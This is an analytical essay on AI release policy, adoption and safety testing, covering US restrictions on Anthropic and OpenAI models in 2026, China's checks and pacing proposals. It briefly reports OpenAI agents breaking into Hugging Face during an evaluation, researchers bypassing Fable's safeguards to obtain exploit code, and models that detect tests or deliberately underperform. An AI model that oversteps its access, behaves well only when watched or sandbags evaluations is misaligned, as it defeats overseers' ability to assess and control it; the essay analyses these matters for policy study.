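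A 5 per cent advantage therefore matters a great deal when accidents consume most of the benefit, and very little when they are rare. Jackson judges that the incidents so far have done fairly little damage and have mostly hurt the people who caused them, a situation closest to the top row. But two months of testing might cut losses from accidents by more than 5 per cent, though nobody has measured the real reduction. If it cut them by a quarter, B would catch up after 34 months in the top row instead of 13.5 years. B's advantage would shrink if A's accidents spread across the border.

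Most of Jackson's proposals concern what happens after a model is released. For example, he proposes that firms limit how fast AI agents can act and what they can access, and that power companies keep a way to run the grid without AI. A country could do all of this without delaying any model's release, so his argument supports careful use more strongly than later launches.

### Surveys and experiments on trust

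Stimson cites the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, in which 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States. It argues that Western countries need rigorous outside testing to win the public trust that wide deployment requires.

The comparison cannot show that testing causes adoption, because it doesn't measure testing and the two countries differ in many other ways. Stimson gives several explanations for the gap. Digital payments, health care and transport improved daily life in China within a generation, while many Westerners associate new technology with stagnant wages and insecure work. Democracies also encourage suspicion of concentrated power. People may also come to trust a tool that works as they get used to it. Some Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

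Trust and use don't match closely. The earlier estimates put use at 36.5 per cent of China's population and 31.3 per cent of working-age Americans. The methods differ, but that gap is much smaller than the gap in trust. In a survey by the nonprofit Fathom, nearly two-thirds of Americans used AI at least weekly (Axios, *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, 2026). *Americans rely on AI but overwhelmingly want government regulation, survey finds* (General, 2026) reports another survey, in which nearly a third used it daily but only 16 per cent trusted it "a great deal". Many people evidently use AI that they do not much trust, at least for tasks where a mistake would do them little harm.

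Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* describes a 2024 survey in which 72 per cent of British respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. But people who feel more comfortable with AI may not use it more.

Experiments can separate cause from effect better than surveys. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) showed people descriptions of fictional AI systems, some with a label certifying that experts had found the system trustworthy. In the largest of their three experiments, with 846 people, the average intention to use a system was 4.04 out of 7 with the label and 3.40 without it. The label had about the same effect for a system that screened job applications as for one that recommended music.

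However, the label also made uncertified systems look worse. People who had seen a certified system rated their intention to use an uncertified one at 3.03, against 3.32 among people who had seen no label. Certification may therefore move some customers from one product to another without adding users. The experiments also measured the effect of the label, not the testing behind it, so an undeserved label might have worked just as well. Participants rated their intentions without using an AI system.

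In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) randomly chose some of more than a thousand American managers and showed them proposed AI regulations. Those managers came to see safety, privacy and bias as more important but became less inclined to adopt AI. They planned to spend more on AI strategy, including ethics, and less on training staff and buying software.

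These results may be compatible. People who saw the label learned that somebody else had already checked the system, whereas managers who saw news of regulation learned that they might have to do the checking themselves. If this difference explains the results, testing by developers is more likely to encourage adoption than duties on every firm that uses AI. But both experiments measured only intentions, and the managers answered before ChatGPT existed.

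### Aviation and nuclear power

Ding has studied why China has such good safety records in civil aviation and nuclear power. In an interview with Schmidt Sciences, he said that American aviation officials had used China as a model when helping India improve. Chinese aviation workers had once feared being punished for reporting mistakes. As Ding understands it from early interviews, the authorities responded by punishing people more for failing to report. American aviation reached a similar standard by protecting people who reported mistakes.

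Ding suspects that a shared reputation helps. A crash by one airline can frighten passengers away from all of them, so the safer companies have a reason to help the weaker ones. They often do this in closed industry associations, where members share embarrassing data they would not publish. The nuclear industry formed its association, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, after the Chernobyl disaster.

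Aviation grew rapidly under a strict safety system, but it is unclear how much of that growth came from safety, since incomes rose and flying became cheaper in the same decades. Much of the safety work Ding describes also happens after an aircraft or reactor enters service, when operators learn from incidents.

Nuclear power shows how much a bad accident can harm an industry. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* cites Fukushima in 2011, where poor enforcement of safety rules contributed to an accident that turned the Japanese public against nuclear energy. The supersonic airliner Concorde is a smaller example. It had flown for more than 20 years without a death, but after its one fatal crash, passenger numbers stayed low and airlines retired it.

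Heavy regulation can also stop expansion. American utilities had already largely stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, as demand for electricity slowed and costs rose. The accident then helped bring about stricter rules, which made unfinished reactors slower and more expensive to complete, and utilities cancelled many of them. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about AI, arguing that governments overreact after a catastrophe, so modest rules now might prevent much harsher ones later.

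AI companies may not share a reputation the way airlines do. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, yet more American businesses used AI that autumn than a year earlier. But the break-in did little visible harm to ordinary users, so the public might react very differently to an accident that killed people.

### China's checks before release

China combines compulsory checks with fast deployment. Navigating AI Risks notes that a 2022 regulation required companies to submit security assessments of their recommendation algorithms. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The checks have mostly taken weeks, apart from the early delay to Baidu's ERNIE Bot, and generative AI has still reached a large share of the population.

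A country can require checks before release and still spread AI quickly, as China has. But China's rules exempt organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a factory can use a model without registering anything. China's experience is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if every industrial use needed approval.

The checks also largely concern political content. A model can avoid every forbidden topic and still accept an attacker's requests, as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did in SaferAI's tests. It would therefore be a mistake to credit these checks with preventing the accidents Jackson has in mind, or to assume that tests for dangerous abilities would take the same few weeks. Ding told Schmidt Sciences that several Chinese groups were developing their own safety evaluations, including tests of whether a model can lie to its users.

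### What tests can miss

A test supports confidence only if its result helps predict how the model will behave in use. AI models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore have to try to work out how a model that detects a test would behave outside it.

Tests of behaviour, such as whether a model will deceive its users or break out of its permitted workspace, are the most affected when a model suspects it is being tested. A model that behaves well for that reason may behave differently in ordinary use. Tests of ability are less affected, because a model that writes a working exploit has shown that it can. Their results are misleading only if the model deliberately performs badly.

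Tests of ability can understate what a model can do, because testers usually limit how much computing power an agent can use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising the limit changes which tasks agents can solve. According to Cottier, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. Ordinary users may therefore be able to afford an ability a year after launch that testers missed because it was too expensive to bring out.

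Testing a model only once can also make it look more reliable than it is. In one test of customer-service agents that Hugging Face describes, performance fell from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when agents had to succeed eight times in a row. A business that bought such an agent based on the first figure would soon find it less reliable than expected.

Even an accurate result goes out of date as developers change their models and the software around them, and as users find new uses for both. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend continuous monitoring, with new reviews after major changes. Laboratory tests also cannot reproduce the conditions of every workplace, as hospitals found with Epic's sepsis tool. If buyers treat a pass as a guarantee, they may do less checking of their own, and an accident could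 then damage their confidence more than if nobody had certified the system.

Pre-launch tests can also come too late, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during a safety evaluation. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, responded that public release "is just no longer the important barrier for harm", and some evaluators want outside testing to start during training. METR instead spent a month assessing the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Assessments like this do not have to delay a launch, since they can take place while the developer is still training its models or using them internally.

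## What governments and developers with adoption strategies have done about release

The United States and China both made wide AI adoption a national aim in 2025. If the argument from deployment breadth is right, governments with that aim should push for earlier release and fewer restrictions. But in June 2026 the US government forced one leading developer to withdraw its best models and asked another to hold back its best model. It relaxed both restrictions within three weeks. The restrictions count against a simple prediction of looser release, although the government's wish for wide adoption may have helped keep them short.

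### GPT-2 in 2019

The first well-known staged release predated all of these policies. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, fearing that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Two young researchers had already published their own copy of the full-sized model in August.

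OpenAI made these decisions without a government order. The nine-month delay did little economic harm, since GPT-2 could write a plausible paragraph but was no use to most firms. The case shows that a developer may choose caution when few customers are waiting, but in 2026 many were waiting for leading models.

### Adoption as a national aim

The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan identifies the main bottleneck as "limited and slow adoption of AI, particularly within large, established organizations" and calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry. This emphasis on adoption is close to Ding's view. But the plan also states that America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world, so it pursues both wide adoption and a lead in capability.

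China's State Council published AI Plus a month later. Besides the penetration targets for 2027 and 2030, it set a goal of entering a new stage of the "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" by 2035. It also backed open-source AI and encouraged universities to give students credit for contributing to it.

The American plan called for the government to evaluate national security risks in frontier models, and the Chinese plan called for systems to monitor AI risks and respond to emergencies. A restriction in 2026 therefore did not necessarily contradict either plan.

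At first the US government did what the argument predicts. In 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring developers to share safety test results, and that December he moved against state AI laws. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that Trump told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome state laws and considered using federal funding to pressure the states. The government changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026.

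### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May, with technology executives present, but cancelled the event. He signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony. The revision reportedly cut the period in which the government could examine a model from 90 days to 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico, which called the change the AI industry's "latest victory" against heavier federal oversight.

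In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a lobbyist and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the change only a minor win for the industry, because the rest of the order seemed much the same as earlier drafts. The government would still decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", and companies still feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

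Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, officials develop classified tests of cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to these models and work with it to choose "trusted partners", who receive them early. The order does not allow these provisions to be used to create a compulsory licence for new models.

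Under the order, the government may have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. Many news reports described the 30 days as a wait before general release, but the order sets no limit on how long those partners then have the model to themselves. A developer that followed both steps could therefore keep the public waiting for more than 30 days.

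In the same document, Trump credits his administration with "accelerating responsible AI adoption across government and industry" and tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. He evidently thought officials could restrict a model at first and still spread it. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, which might help small defenders that an approved list leaves out.

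### From the June directive to the July launch

Ten days later the government imposed a much stricter measure, an export control directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. The directive covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

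The restrictions then changed quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable: the public; Mythos: vetted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models | Nobody among Anthropic's customers |
| 26 June | The department clears a limited return of Mythos 5 | A set of American organisations |
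| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 at the government's request | A small group of trusted partners |
| 30 June | The department lifts its controls on both Anthropic models | Fable: the public from 1 July; Mythos: American partners first |
| 8 July | The government reportedly clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch | The public, once OpenAI launches it |

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. During the preview, the government approved each customer's access individually, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). The Next Web called this the first launch of an American frontier model under a government-managed access list.

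The public lost access to Fable for 19 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days for clearance to launch GPT-5.6 broadly. Both delays are short compared with the time a technology takes to spread. In the earlier example, where AI's benefits total 100 over twenty years of full use, a 12-day delay would reduce that total by at most 0.16.

To get Fable back on the market, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. But it also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered blocked requests instead, so users could keep working but got lower-quality answers.

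### Reasons the government gave

In May, Trump said he had cancelled the first signing because the United States was leading China and everybody else, and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). He could have meant a lead in invention, adoption or both.

The June order gives national security as the reason for examining models. Trump wrote that advanced AI makes the country stronger but brings security problems that agencies have to handle together. The White House added on social media that developers would share their best cyber models to protect critical infrastructure.

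The government said far less about the directive of 12 June, citing national security authorities in its letter to Anthropic but giving no details of the concern. When the Commerce Department eased the restrictions two weeks later, a spokesman said the department had worked to keep America the global leader in AI "while safeguarding our security". The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a letter that its efforts to address the risks had "yielded significant progress" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

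### Reported reasons

The companies, journalists and outside experts gave more specific explanations. Anthropic traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) attributes American policy to several motives, including anxiety about China's access to the best models and uncertainty about what those models can do. The restrictions on foreigners also affected allies. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days.

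Anthropic was also in a dispute with the government. The company wanted limits on military use of its models, and in March the Defense Department had declared it a supply-chain risk. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, accepts that the June restrictions may have been legitimate but argues that the administration's record of targeting its opponents leaves little reason to trust it. The Center is a progressive think tank that often criticizes Trump. The dispute could explain why the directive was so harsh, but not why the government also asked OpenAI, which had a contract with the Defense Department, to limit GPT-5.6.

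Reports about the shorter review period mention lobbying. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump postponed the May signing after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. If this is right, companies subject to the review helped to shorten it. They would have wanted to sell early whether or not the government cared about diffusion.

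### The companies' objections

Anthropic objected to the evidence and the procedure. It found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. It argued that no leading developer could release anything new if a narrow weakness like this was enough to recall a product. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with transparent and fair procedures.

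Anthropic was defending its product, but its comparison with other models is a strong point if its tests were sound. In that case, restricting Fable would have delayed few attackers, because they could have used other models. The government may have worried less about the one demonstration than about what a more skilled user could do with the same technique. Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of this, and researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the old and new safeguards were both very strong.

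OpenAI's objection was closer to the argument for wide deployment. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". OpenAI complied because it thought a short preview was the best route to a wide release within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the arrangement "bad news" when he introduced it to the public.

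Neither company rejected government testing. At the end of June, Anthropic promised to expand officials' early access to its models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to work with the government's evaluators and computing power for their research. So the companies' public dispute with the government was mainly about who should decide, on what evidence and for how long.

There was also a legal objection. Export rules were written mainly for goods and technical information, and an essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether they cover a foreigner's potential access to answers a model has not yet produced. A Biden administration rule would have created an export category for model weights, which might have suited the June directive better, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

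### An unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary system. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to review it. Participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so it is unclear how final the framework was.

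高 reports that the framework covers only closed models, and that advisers told the companies there would be no such tests of open-weight models for now. This exception is odd from a safety standpoint, because nobody can recall open weights after their release. It fits better with wanting AI to be widely used, since the AI Action Plan had encouraged open models and many firms want to run AI on their own machines. But the most capable open models were Chinese, so officials may instead have seen no American one strong enough to need a review.

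The companies wanted different things from the government. OpenAI favoured one national standard that would replace state laws. Anthropic supported compulsory testing and opposed removing state laws unless an equally strong federal law replaced them. Google proposed an independent body, overseen by the government, to verify voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia opposed early limits on open models, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued speed up innovation and its spread. These positions roughly match the companies' commercial interests. Nvidia, for example, hopes many developers will buy its chips.

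Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its standards and its grounds for the June restrictions. The White House framework for testing AI models was still secret in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in October, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions*. Conner asked which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Keeping the tests secret is defensible because attackers could learn from them, but keeping the timetable secret is harder to defend because hospitals and firms need it to plan.

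Critics call the result a de facto licensing system. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk. Her view is plausible, since OpenAI accepted its limited preview two weeks after Anthropic lost both models. The system remains formally voluntary. Its effect on release dates is unknown because outsiders cannot see how many models officials have delayed.

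### The September accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September the administration announced another order and an accord with six companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord's provisions on internal controls, audits and board oversight are all voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

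The AI labs' safety commitments had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the published commitments do not require companies to wait for them before releasing a model, so a company could meet every deadline without delaying a release.

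Congress is considering stronger measures. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the first version of the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July. That version would have required the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents under uniform national standards. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, wanted oversight to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation".

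*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What happens before release |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations evaluate models, with no binding federal safety standards |
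| MONITOR Act | A developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies test models against federal standards |

None of these bills is law. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as a way to formalise what the administration already does. The act would delay the release of some models compared with a purely voluntary system, but customers could plan around a published procedure.

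### Open weights and foreign access in China

China has no public equivalent of the June directive. Its adopted rules on release mainly cover services offered to the public in China. In 2020 the government added some AI technologies, such as personalised recommendation based on data analysis, to the list of technologies that companies need a licence to export. That list was not designed for language models, and it is uncertain how far it could cover them.

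In 2026 there was also debate about whether China should limit foreign access to its best models, and whether its developers should keep publishing their weights. Proposals and press reports are weaker evidence than rules, and forecasts of a Chinese ban are weaker still. The best model with downloadable weights was still Chinese in December, so the debate had not ended open release by then.

Zhipu's delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 shows that a developer in a country with very ambitious adoption targets can still choose a form of cautious release. But one company's delay doesn't show what the government wanted, and a developer may have commercial reasons to sell access to a model before giving it away.

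A country that wants its own firms to adopt open models would find it hard to limit foreign access, because people abroad can download the same files. To keep foreigners out, Chinese developers would have to offer their best models only as hosted services with identity checks, which would also prevent Chinese firms from running those models on their own machines. Anthropic had a similar problem with a hosted model in June, when it had to cut off Americans because it could not identify which users were foreigners.

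Chinese developers could have less incentive to publish their weights if they took the lead. Open weights help a trailing developer win users from better-known rivals, and they give away little that those rivals lack. If the best Chinese model were better than every American one, publishing its weights would give foreign armed forces and companies something they could not get elsewhere. This is speculation, but China's openness may depend on its position in the race as well as its desire for diffusion.

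### How much adoption policy explains

The simple prediction fits US policy poorly. The US government wanted wide adoption throughout the period from July 2025 to December 2026, but it moved from removing rules to restricting individual models. The goal of wide adoption cannot explain that change by itself. The danger had changed, because Mythos had shown in April how well a model could find and exploit software flaws. The June order fits this explanation, since it defines covered models by their cyber abilities and does not cover other kinds of AI.

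Fear of foreign access explains the form of the June directive better than cyber risk does. If officials had thought Fable too dangerous for anyone, they would have had little reason to exempt American users, some of whom are criminals. Under Ding's theory, a country gains mainly from adoption at home, so it gives up fairly little by banning foreigners. A government that believes in diffusion could therefore still issue such a ban. The ban also stopped American firms from using Fable, but only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users, and officials may not have foreseen this.

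A temporary lead might make any of these delays easier to accept, because a country whose best models are months ahead can wait 12 days without falling behind. But in May, Trump argued against delay because a review might endanger the lead. A lead can therefore be used to argue for either caution or haste, depending on whether a leader thinks a short delay could lose it.

Concern for adoption may still have affected the length of the restrictions. In the twenty-year example, cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 would save up to 0.82 out of 100 for a model that had to wait the full time. The government also restored public access to Fable quickly, and the order sought to bring advanced tools to small hospitals and banks. Officials who wanted safety checks but disliked slow deployment might make these decisions, but so might officials who were listening to AI companies or who thought they were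 in a sprint.

There are too few cases to tell these explanations apart. The two main American restrictions came from the same government in the same month, and the first probably influenced how OpenAI responded to the second. China differs from the United States in its political system, its access to chips and its developers' business models, so comparing the two countries cannot isolate the effect of adoption policy either. The cases do not include a similar country that faced the same dangerous models without wanting to spread AI widely. Such a country might have restricted the models for months.

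The review system could provide better evidence. If concern for diffusion influences officials, they should finish faster with a model that many ordinary firms are waiting for than with an equally dangerous one with few civilian uses. Outsiders could check this if the government published the start and end dates of each review.

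## Whether a country can slow its most capable models and still spread AI widely

A country could probably delay releasing its most capable models by a few months and still spread AI widely, because most of its firms make little use of the models already on sale. This is less likely if the delay lasts years, or if the newest model can do valuable work that older ones cannot. Delaying release also doesn't prevent every danger, since a developer can lose control of a model before releasing it.

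### Pacing and late release

Pacing means developing future models more slowly, which is different from delaying the release of a finished one. A developer that paces itself might postpone training its next model from November to January while selling its current one to anyone.

News reports often confuse delaying a model's training with delaying a release. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed training a model, but the headline of Nolan (2026) was *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. As Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the postponement did not change which models customers could use.

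Supporters of pacing mean different things by it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a given level of ability. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls the term vague and would slow only the riskiest kinds of research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible.

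### How much a country can gain from existing models

Very roughly, a country's benefit from AI depends on how useful the models are and how fully the economy uses them:

benefit = usefulness × adoption

If a country gets 20 per cent of the benefit today's models could give it, wider adoption that raises that share to 24 per cent increases its benefit by 20 per cent, as much as a model 20 per cent more useful would. If the country already gets 80 per cent, the same four points add only 5 per cent. Early in a technology's diffusion, a country can therefore gain a great deal without better models.

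Nobody has measured what share of AI's possible benefit comes from models already released. But in the autumn of 2026, about three quarters of American businesses reported no recent use of AI, which suggests that much of the benefit from those models is still unrealized.

The table compares two imaginary countries. Both start at 20, where 100 is what today's models would be worth in full use.

| Year | Models improve 10% a year, adoption rises 4 points a year | Models stay the same, adoption rises 8 points a year |
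|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4 | 28 |
| 2 | 33.9 | 36 |
| 3 | 42.6 | 44 |
| 4 | 52.7 | 52 |
| 5 | 64.4 | 60 |

The country that stops improving its models does better for three years and worse from the fourth year on. Faster adoption can therefore make up for a short slowdown, but a long slowdown eventually holds the economy back.

The result depends on the second country doubling its speed of adoption. If its adoption rose by only four points a year, it would be behind from the first year, with 24 against 26.4. Even with the doubling, it would be slightly behind from the first year if the other country's models improved by 20 per cent a year. A hospital's staff do not learn to use AI just because research slows, so the case for combining wide adoption with caution needs some way of turning the slowdown into adoption.

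### The Institute for Progress proposal

IFP's August 2026 proposal is meant to provide one. It concerns research that AI systems carry out with little human help. The government and companies would first specify which of these research activities are likely to cause severe harm, and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work.

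Some of these resources would go to spreading AI more widely, by running existing models for more users and developing new applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. The rest would go to making models safer or helping society withstand their effects. IFP writes that AI could still improve much faster than it does today, because the policy would limit only the most dangerous research.

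IFP does not think the automation of AI research justifies moving resources this way yet, but it wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to prepare guidelines in case it later does. If the government waited for a crisis, it might respond with something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres, which would also prevent companies from serving more customers.

Computing power is the easiest resource to shift from running experiments to answering customers' requests, since many of the same chips can do both. Anthropic had to ration its Fable model in July 2026, so extra capacity would have let more people use it. But most firms that don't use AI lack skills, usable records or time to reorganise, and an AI company's spare chips won't provide those. A researcher who designs training methods may also be a poor adviser to a small manufacturer. To speed up adoption much, the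 government would probably have to help the adopters as well, for example through the field services that Ding proposed.

IFP also wants any early policy to avoid disadvantaging cautious companies and countries. This is difficult because a laboratory that moves its chips away from research gives its competitors a chance to overtake it.

### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. But Amodei wants the industry to "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

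The delays affect different stages, as the account in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, makes clear.

| Decision | What it delays | Immediate effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January | The next generation of models | None |
| Pause general release of new frontier models until misuse filters improve | Models that are ready or nearly ready | They keep using older models |
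| Delay full internal deployment of one model | Use by Anthropic's own staff | None |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | The model's contribution to its successors | None |

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei said Anthropic needed the six weeks to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision, and he was prepared to extend the delay. Only the pause in general release is cautious release in the usual sense. It lasts until the filters are good enough, so customers cannot know how long they will wait.

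Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened, although the company had been public for less than two weeks and other news may have moved the price.

Some people doubted the delay was real. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out. But Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, which would be a drastic step to take just to disguise a normal pause.

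### What the AI Futures Project expects the delays to achieve

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, welcomed the announcement but expects the six-week pretraining delay to achieve very little. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that, in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start pretraining in January with better methods than it had in November.

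A waiting period slows research because developers can't use their newest model to build its successor until the wait ends. Each new model has its own wait, so the effects can accumulate, unlike those of a release test that runs while the next model is in training. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, much longer than the 14 days Anthropic is trying. The table gives the group's median estimates if developers keep to the wait throughout a period of rapid progress.

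| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait assume it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The comparison is still useful for a country that wants wide adoption, because the 14-day wait might slow dangerous research more than the six-week delay does, and a developer could sell the new model to ordinary firms throughout those 14 days.

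The form of a legal limit can also affect how widely AI spreads. Amodei prefers to block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities, because this gives companies a reason to make models safer. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a cap would leave them free to use their other chips to serve customers, while a block on deployment could keep a finished model from everyone. Lifland wants to slow AI far more than Amodei does, but his preferred method might interfere less with adoption.

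### The case for international agreement

Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could not slow down for years by itself without losing its lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without letting the United States fall behind.

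The disagreement is about how hard the safety problem is. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", while Lifland doubts that anyone is a year or two away from knowing how to control AI much more capable than people. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls even Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate", but agrees with Amodei that the American lead allows reasonable precautions. Securing a model's weights may take only months, but solving an open scientific problem may take years.

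An agreement would also need a way to check that each side had slowed down. Anthropic acknowledged this when it suggested a global mechanism in June, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of improvised decisions. IFP expects that, with today's technology, a reliable international agreement would require large-scale inspections or even the closure of data centres, so it recommends research into less intrusive methods.

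Distrust is another obstacle. In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a compact between Washington and Beijing (Gonzalez, 2026, *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*). But Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping controls on chip exports. Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that both sides of the American debate are trying to contain China (Qi Xijia, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). A state newspaper has reason to choose experts who say this, but a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask why China should slow down while the United States restricts chip exports to it.

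A slowdown of many years would also reduce adoption more than Anthropic's six weeks. In the imaginary comparison above, the country with unchanged models fell behind in the fourth year even though it spread AI twice as fast.

### People who want no slowdown

In September, President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown. He said that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that people were warning of things that would not happen, although he accepted that guardrails were possible (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, advised, "Run as fast as you can" (quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*). His argument could be right even though Nvidia sells the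 chips that developers need to move faster.

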